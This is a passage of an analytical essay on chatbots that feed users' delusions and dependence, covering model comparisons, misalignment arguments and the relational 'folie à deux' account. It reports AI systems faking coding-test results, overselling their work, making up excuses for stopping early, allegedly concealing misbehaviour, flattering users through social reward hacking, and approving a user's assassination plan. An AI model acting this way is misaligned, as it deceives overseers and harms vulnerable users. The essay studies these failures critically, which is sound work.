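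DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did worst by far, and in one conversation encouraged a user who was about to risk his life. In almost a fifth of its replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro told users that they were not crazy. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 did well, and Kimi K2, also Chinese, did not go along with the delusions at all. But *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (Clegg, 2025) describes another simulation study in which every model could fail to challenge delusional content, though to different degrees.

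These companies all train a model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it. If that method always produced a drive to feed delusions, the models should have been more alike. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is especially informative, because OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy between the two. Training may also explain Kimi K2's success. Its developers describe training that relies heavily on tasks with checkable answers, which gives flattery less chance of earning a reward, though nobody has shown that this was the reason.

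The differences among the eleven models are still compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training produces strange drives and that nobody can predict which ones. They would have more trouble explaining how a company could set this behaviour as it liked, but the test does not show that any company can.

One result suggests that they can't yet. Claude Sonnet 4 did well in this test but badly in Spiral-Bench, a similar test whose simulated user is curious and overexcited instead of distressed. When the researcher pasted messages from Spiral-Bench into Anthropic's website, Claude's replies became wild, but messages from his own test didn't have this effect. Zvi thinks that Claude reinforced only particular kinds of belief, while GPT-4o reinforced anything. Anthropic may have trained its model to recognise one sort of person in trouble but not another, which is close to what Yudkowsky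 and Soares mean by a brittle drive.

The transcripts also give some support to the claim that models know they should respond differently. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it replies, wrote in its reasoning that it should ground an excited user in scientific rigour. But its reply first told him that his equation linking constants of nature was plausible, and only then called for checks.

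This test provides only weak evidence either way. The same model played the users and graded the replies, no psychiatrist was involved, and the simulated users wrote long messages in perfect English, which real people in these conversations often don't do.

Specialists also disagree about what a good reply would be. The researcher drew some of his criteria from a therapy manual, which favours gentle questions over contradiction. Kimi K2 scored well for resisting delusions because it was blunt, but the manual would discourage treating people that way. Yudkowsky praised the test but objected to grading ordinary models as therapists. He would rather they said outright when they thought someone was wrong than learned to steer people towards a belief without their noticing. If specialists disagree this much, developers may not have a single clear intention for a model to depart from.

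### Steering without a plan

A chatbot could be goal-directed in a weak sense if its replies reliably moved conversations towards some outcome, such as a user who feels understood and special, much as water runs downhill from wherever it starts without any plan to reach the sea. Pursuing a goal strategically requires more. A chatbot strategically trying to sustain Brooks's delusion would have had a reason to talk him out of consulting a rival chatbot, and nothing in Yudkowsky and Soares's account suggests that it tried.

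The chat logs and simulations support the weak kind, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "local behaviors that routinely push in that direction". But their general definition of wanting also includes anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, and the evidence for that is poor. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, a series of practical questions brought a model back to its normal range. In the August test, GPT-4o went along with many delusions but began to object when simulated users became self-destructive, which would be odd if it were working towards their breakdown. California alleges that OpenAI's agents concealed their misbehaviour in the Hugging Face incident. That would be strategic if proved, but those agents were attacking computer systems, not comforting users.

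The agent framing needs only the weak kind of misalignment to explain the harms to vulnerable users. Yudkowsky and Soares need much more to get from there to human extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks their case into steps in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote in late 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. First, they argue, current methods give AIs a tangle of alien drives. Second, such AIs most want a world that is worthless by human standards. Third, a superintelligence with these drives could take over and get what it wants. The chatbot cases bear only on the first step.

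Carlsmith partly accepts that step. He thinks AI motivations may well turn out to be strange, and that relying on such systems to turn down power is extremely dangerous. But he points out that models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human writing, whereas evolution could not aim people at spreading their genes because people had no concept of genes. He also says he has not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal. The misbehaving models he has in mind were mostly trying to finish a task or serve some other purpose that a person could recognise.

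Carlsmith hopes that AIs don't need perfect long-term goals if they reliably refuse certain actions. An image classifier can sort cats differently from a person and still be good enough to use, and he thinks imperfect refusals might be good enough too. The chatbot cases are a bigger problem for this hope than he acknowledges. "Do not encourage a delusion" is a rule about actions, and chatbots that state it correctly have broken it after a friendly user kept talking. These failures didn't require an alien goal or a scheme. Each unreliable refusal harmed one person at a time, but Carlsmith wants refusals to hold where the stakes are far higher.

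### Whether the behaviour comes back in other forms

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that companies will suppress one kind of bad behaviour and another will appear. The first part of this prediction has largely come true. In Moore and colleagues' replays of real conversations, GPT-5.4 hardly ever endorsed a delusion, while GPT-4o often did.

How much this should count against their theory depends on what they expected. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment treat bad incidents as evidence that it is hard, but don't treat the lack of more incidents as evidence that it is easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a popular chatbot had a 90% chance of feeding delusions if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 60% chance if alignment is fairly easy. The cases then multiply the odds on the alien-drives theory by 1.5. If a later model had only a 40% chance of nearly stopping under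 that theory, and an 80% chance under the other view, the improvement halves those odds, leaving them at 0.75 times their starting value. But Yudkowsky and Soares said in advance that they expected patches to work. If they would also have said 80%, the improvement changes nothing, and the odds stay at 1.5 times their starting value. That is a fair defense, but it means that only the second half of their forecast can test the theory.

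The best evidence for the second half is a laboratory experiment by Williams and colleagues, who filtered their booking assistant's training data but left the reward unchanged. The model stopped lying and earned the reward with a subtler trick instead. A company that filters flattery out of its training data but still trains on approval should expect something similar.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, oversell their work on difficult tasks and make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. Like flattery, overselling makes a reply look better to the person judging it. It probably did not replace flattery, since the two faults existed at the same time in different companies' models. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which faked the results of coding tests in February 2025, two months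 before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. To show that one fault had replaced the other, researchers would have to follow a single line of models and find the second growing as the first declined.

Lu and colleagues tried a different sort of remedy, which worked on several faults at once. While a model was replying, they checked its position on the assistant scale and pushed it back whenever it fell too low. If h stands for the model's internal numbers at some point in the calculation, v for the direction of the scale and τ for the lowest normal reading, the correction is

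new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

For example, suppose v has a length of one, the reading h·v is 3 and the floor τ is 5. The formula then adds 2 units of v, which raises the reading to 5. If the reading is already above the floor, nothing changes. This correction cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a character to get round the safeguards, with no loss on tests of general ability. In replayed conversations, the corrected models also stopped confirming a user's delusions and encouraged lonely users to see other people.

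A single correction that reduces several faults is some evidence against whack-a-mole, in which each fault would be expected to need its own patch. The evidence is weak because the researchers had checked their chosen setting on the same replayed conversations, and about 40% of the harmful replies to the character prompts remained. Also, no one trained a model with the correction in place, which is when a new fault would be most likely to appear.

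Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers will keep fixing one bad behaviour and finding another only until models are clever enough to fake the behaviour engineers want to see. After that, Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect models to behave well in tests, so good test results could no longer count as evidence against their view.

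## The harms explained by the relationship between user and chatbot

A relational account attributes the harm to the two-way exchange between user and chatbot, whereas the product explanation attributes it to what a company sold and the misalignment explanation to what a model learned. Over months, each side's messages shape the other's, and together they may do harm that neither would have done alone. This idea is much older than the lawsuits, because people began confiding in conversational programs in the 1960s.

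### What the early warnings forecast

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a prepared reply. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier (Weizenbaum, 1966). Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant.

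Weizenbaum saw a narrow danger in 1966. In his paper's discussion section, reprinted in *ELIZA* (Bilofsky, 1981), the manual for a home-computer version, he observed that users supplied the understanding themselves by crediting the program with knowledge and insight. He worried that people who made important decisions using computer output might credit it with judgement too. He didn't mention attachment or illness. He also hoped for a better ELIZA that would notice contradictions in a user's beliefs, and expected that conversations with it "would often turn into arguments", whereas the families describe chatbots that argued far too little.

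In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum described how his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it (quoted in Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*). He was also shocked that therapists suggested automated therapy, according to a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Joseph Weizenbaum*. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

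The secretary wasn't ill, so that is less of a forecast of the recent cases than it sounds. Weizenbaum seems to have meant a mistaken belief about the machine, and The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* presents the book as a warning against confusing people with machines. He was also describing what he had already seen, and he didn't estimate how many people would be harmed.

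*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) examines how people respond to computers and other media. As Kirk and colleagues summarise this work, people treat a machine socially if it gives social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and seems to be the source of its messages. In experiments by Nass and colleagues, people preferred computers that flattered them. These researchers specifically predicted how people would behave, nearly thirty years before OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. But they didn't predict harm, and most such experiments lasted a single session.

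In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. It sorted 21 risks into six areas, including harm from human-computer interaction. They warned that people who see a chatbot as human-like may rely on it too much, use it unsafely or reveal private information. The paper did not list delusion or dependence on a companion chatbot as separate risks, and it did not estimate how likely each risk was.

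The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard came closest to anticipating the delusion cases. In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, he asked whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, he reasoned that talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine creates a mental conflict that might set off psychosis in someone predisposed to it, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. He imagined one patient who thought a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another who thought he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet. Nobody had verified a case at that point.

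Østergaard named the people at risk, the harm and a possible mechanism about two years before most of the press coverage. His imagined patients resemble many of those in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, but grandiose and persecutory themes are common in psychosis, so choosing them took little foresight. He did not estimate how often the harm occurs, and his question did not cover emotional dependence or people with no predisposition. His follow-up, Østergaard (2025), is titled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*.

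The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* reports that psychiatrists at Østergaard's university later searched the records of about 54,000 patients and found the 38 Danish patients whom chatbots seemed to have harmed, about 7 in every 10,000. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says he is "quite certain" chatbots can cause delusions, but that his opinion is "quite uninteresting" until someone tests it.

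### User and chatbot amplifying each other

*Folie à deux*, French for "madness of two", is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to someone close to them. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) apply the term to chatbots in *Technological folie à deux*. Two of them are clinicians who had seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

In their theory, chatbots and users both have habits that make the problem worse. Chatbots tend to agree with users, adapt to the conversation and sound confident whether or not they are right. Users favour evidence for what they already believe, and people with psychosis often reach firm conclusions from little evidence. Together these habits drive the kind of loop that Weilnhammer and colleagues described.

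Dohnány and colleagues tested the theory with 300 simulated ten-turn conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, and another played the chatbot. The researchers varied the worker's level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six conversational styles, from inquisitive to paranoid. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. A more paranoid message from the worker predicted a more paranoid reply (a coefficient of 0.45), and a more paranoid reply predicted a more paranoid next message from the worker (0.37).

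This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, at least when researchers instruct some of them to be paranoid. It doesn't show that people's beliefs change in the same way. Mehta and colleagues found influence in both directions in real chat logs, though they could not prove it was causal. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the theory has to include both the user and the chatbot. If a chatbot's replies contain 1.2 times as much suspicion as the user's messages, and the user absorbs 90% of the suspicion in each reply, every exchange multiplies the user's suspicion by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. After 20 exchanges it is about 4.7 times as strong. If a less suggestible user absorbs only 70%, the multiplier is 0.84, and suspicion falls to about 3% of its starting level over the same 20 exchanges. Suspicion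 also fades if the first user talks to a chatbot that returns only 0.8 times as much, because the multiplier is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A company that tested the first chatbot only on less suggestible users would not see suspicion grow.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the name *folie à deux*. In a classic case, someone with a psychotic illness passes delusions to a person without one, but a chatbot has no such illness. The latest diagnostic manuals no longer list the condition separately. Dohnány and colleagues partly anticipated the objection by using "belief" for a chatbot only as shorthand for its ability to play a character with beliefs.

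They also describe the exchange as a "single-person echo chamber", in which users' own interpretations come back to them distorted and amplified. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses the same description. This description avoids treating the chatbot as a patient, but it leaves out what chatbots add. Ms. A asked about her dead brother, and it was ChatGPT that brought up tools for "digital resurrection".

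The older comparison with *folie à deux* suggests a test. Doctors traditionally treated the condition by separating the two people, and the one who had taken on the delusion often recovered. If a chatbot can take the other person's place, some users should recover soon after they stop talking to it, without medication. Ms. A recovered in hospital, but she also took an antipsychotic, so her case can't show whether stopping the conversations would have been enough.

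### Aligning a chatbot with someone who is changing

Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI system changes both what users want and how they judge what they get. Researchers trying to make AI systems do what people want usually assume instead that a person's wishes are stable and that the system does not affect them. Kirk and colleagues call the attempt to account for these changes in users "socioaffective alignment".

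For example, in January a man might want a chatbot to encourage him to see his friends. By June, after months of the chatbot's easy company, he might prefer it not to mention them. A chatbot that did what he wanted both times would get good ratings throughout, but the result might have dismayed him in January.

On their account, a series of chats feels like a relationship when each side affects the other, earlier chats shape later ones and no replacement would do. They expected memory and personalisation to strengthen all three. Perceiving a relationship is enough to change the user's behaviour, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

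Kirk and colleagues call the resulting failure "social reward hacking". Ordinary reward hacking happens when a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, as Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot might. In the social version, a chatbot's flattery or emotional appeals raise its ratings or prolong conversations but harm the user's long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

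Their paper came out in February 2025, four months after Megan Garcia sued and about two months before the GPT-4o update. It describes users' heartbreak when companion apps changed their policies and their grief when services closed, so its account of emotional dependence was partly fitted to known cases. It also forecasts, without figures, that personalisation would deepen these bonds. It deals mainly with attachment and changing preferences, and does little to explain psychosis.

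### A delusion shared with a chatbot

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a delusion can lie partly outside the user's head. She builds on a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook of useful facts, such as a museum's address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler thinks a chatbot can play a similar role for someone who trusts it, consults it constantly and has personalised it. On her view, if Otto used a chatbot instead and it added an invented museum to his favourites, his memory would be wrong as well as the chatbot's output.

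She is more interested in cases where the false belief starts with the user. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, the British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle believing he was an assassin. When he told Sarai, his Replika companion, that he planned to kill the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise." He also asked whether it still loved him, knowing he was an assassin, and it said it did.

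Sarai expressed approval of Chail's plan, which a notebook could only have recorded. People check their sense of reality against other people's, such as by asking whether someone else can hear a ringing noise. Osler argues that Sarai seemed to provide this check while taking Chail's version of reality as its starting point. A cult can do the same, but a person has to find one and be accepted by it.

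Osler uses this to explain why Chail acted. Psychiatrists have long observed that patients often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler noted that his patients who thought they were generals never tried to behave like generals. Osler speculates that Sarai's agreement made Chail's belief feel shared and so easier to act on. One case can't establish this, especially as Chail also had hallucinations and depression, and some people with psychosis act on delusions without any chatbot.

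She says that much of her argument holds even if readers reject the idea that minds extend into notebooks and software. That seems right, but it also suggests that the idea adds little to the causal explanation. The chatbot's approval and constant availability, and Chail's illness, would have had the same effects if the delusion had been entirely in his head.

### A familiar kind of delusion

Carlbring and Andersson observe that people with psychosis have always drawn on the technology of their day, which supports the simpler view that a chatbot mostly supplies the theme of a delusion, as television once did. Hudon and Stip (2025) accept that "AI psychosis" isn't a new syndrome, but argue that chatbots differ from earlier technology because they take part in a dialogue and mirror the user's emotions. They think these differences can affect when a psychosis begins or what form it takes.

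These views lead to different predictions. If chatbots only supply the themes of delusions, more patients should talk about conscious machines, while the number who become psychotic stays about the same. If chatbots bring on psychosis, that number should rise, or people should develop it at a younger age. Health registers could show a large change, though drug use and other causes might also affect the figures.

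John Torous's classification allows for both possibilities. He told the Harvard Gazette that a chatbot can be a catalyst, triggering psychosis in someone with no history of it; an amplifier, worsening existing symptoms; or a co-author, encouraging risky actions through a story it develops with the user. The relational account adds most to the explanation of co-author cases such as Chail's. Torous considers catalyst cases very hard to prove, particularly from press reports.

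### Does the account predict too much?

No deaths or breakdowns linked to ELIZA are known, although people could buy it for their home computers by 1981. Bilofsky's manual warned buyers that the program was not a "computer psychiatrist" and offered no medical benefit. If a few minutes with ELIZA could make normal people seriously delusional, many people should have been harmed in the decades after its release. The social responses that Reeves and Nass described also seem very common, while serious harm seems rare.

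Supporters can reply that ELIZA lacked most of the loop, because it discarded nearly everything the user typed and added no ideas. Its multiplier in the earlier calculation would have been well below 1. A modern chatbot, by contrast, can remember a user's suspicion and elaborate on it for weeks.

This explanation is plausible, but it is fitted to cases that are already known. Anyone can explain any number of harms by setting the multiplier above 1 for the people who were harmed and below 1 for everyone else. Researchers could turn the explanation into a forecast by measuring the multiplier early in users' conversations and predicting who will get worse, but no such study is known.

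Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy with it. This counts against his claim in his 1966 paper that a program's magic crumbles once someone explains how it works, as he hoped his explanation would do for ELIZA. The relational account should therefore predict that the reminders required in New York and California will do little to reduce dependence.

The evidence on why people believe chatbots also fits poorly with accounts that focus on companionship. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's answers to general-knowledge questions shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, while whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. Someone like the man with the physics theory may trust a chatbot as an expert without feeling close to it.

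### A rival or a shared mechanism

Kirk and colleagues say that their agenda complements existing work. Supporters of either framing can use the relational account without giving up their own. Dohnány and colleagues write that the balance between encouraging companionship and keeping boundaries is "to some extent, a design choice", which fits the tool framing. Social reward hacking fits the agent framing, because the system achieves its reward in a way that nobody intended.

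Explaining these harms by the relationship between user and chatbot requires facts about both, but that doesn't make the explanation a rival to the tool and agent framings. Penicillin can kill a patient who is allergic to it and cure one who isn't, yet doctors still regard it as a drug with a known risk.

The tool framing starts from the user's purpose, but according to his family, Mathias Habib's purpose changed between January and March. The agent framing starts from the model's dispositions, but GPT-4o denied being conscious in a new conversation and claimed to be a kind of mind after Lee's long transcript. If the conversation helped produce both the user's purpose and the chatbot's behaviour, an explanation that treats either as fixed will miss part of what happened.

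But the relational account still needs facts from the other explanations. Training affects how far a chatbot's behaviour can drift, since the same transcript made Claude Opus 4.5 safer. Illness, age and loneliness affect how easily a conversation can change the user. The relational account is therefore better understood as a mechanism that both framings can adopt than as a third view of what AI is. Its main contribution is that it leads researchers to study the user and the chatbot together over time.

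### Who is responsible

If the harm comes from an exchange, a company may be tempted to argue that the user contributed to it. OpenAI partly argues this in its answer to the Raines. But contributing to a harm isn't the same as being to blame for it. A user whose judgement is changing has to rely on that same judgement to decide whether to stop. A child or someone with psychosis is even less able to notice the change.

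A chatbot can't pay damages or answer for what it did, so responsibility for its side of the exchange falls on the people who trained and sold it. They can also do more than a user to break the loop. In the invented calculation, either side could do so by lowering its own number, but only the company can lower its number for all its users at once. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive describing a companion that is always there and never criticises, and asking "how can you not fall in love with that?" Given that statement, the company can hardly claim that attachment was unforeseeable.

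Dohnány and colleagues point out that some attachment may come just from a chatbot's fluency and adaptability, which also make it useful. Three of them work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, so they have a stake in the question, but the point is reasonable. A company that had taken every sensible precaution might not deserve blame for the remaining cases of harm, though it would still have a duty to look for them.

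To find such cases, they propose a central reporting system like the UK's Yellow Card scheme for the side effects of medicines. Users, teachers and therapists could report problems that laboratory tests had not revealed. They also suggest that clinicians ask patients whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people question, and whether they now talk less to friends and family. Doctors and relatives could then help prevent harm without being made responsible for what the chatbot wrote.

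### Harm from a well-behaved chatbot

The relational account's most distinctive prediction is that an accurate, well-behaved chatbot could still cause harm through intimacy and time. Osler explains that this might happen because a chatbot usually knows about a user's private life only from the user's own account. In her example, she tells Claude that her mother is hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault, and Claude accepts this and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. Fact-checking wouldn't help much, because no public source records what her mother has done.

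A more ordinary case would be a woman who talks to a chatbot every night for a year about her husband's coldness. The chatbot never flatters her. It reminds her that it has heard only one side and suggests a counsellor. But every conversation is still based on her description of the marriage, and the chatbot's saved notes include that description in the next one. She may become much more certain of it than if she had talked to a friend who knew her husband. If that certainty ended a marriage that could have recovered, the chatbot would have contributed to harm without having a clear defect or a tendency to please her.

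The account also predicts that contact with other people will protect users, even if neither the chatbot nor the user's illness changes. The second chatbot that helped Allan Brooks had not taken part in his original conversation. A friend or doctor might help more reliably, since the second chatbot can also go wrong in a long conversation.

There is little evidence on harm from well-behaved chatbots. Fang and colleagues linked longer daily use to dependence, but participants chose how long to talk, so the link can't show that well-behaved chatbots cause harm. In the steering-vector trials, a chatbot that avoided relationships held up better over time than one that sought them, so the chatbot's behaviour clearly matters as well as the time spent with it.

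A longer trial could test whether these harms come from the relationship or from faults in the chatbot. Researchers would randomly assign people to use a model that almost never flatters users or endorses delusions, for either a few minutes or an hour a day, with or without memory, for a year. They would measure dependence and ask both the participants and their friends about any quarrels. If longer use and memory made people more dependent or more one-sided about their quarrels, that would support the relational account, which predicts this effect when the tool and agent framings do not. If they made no difference, the remaining harms would more probably come from faults in the chatbots, and better training might be enough to prevent them.
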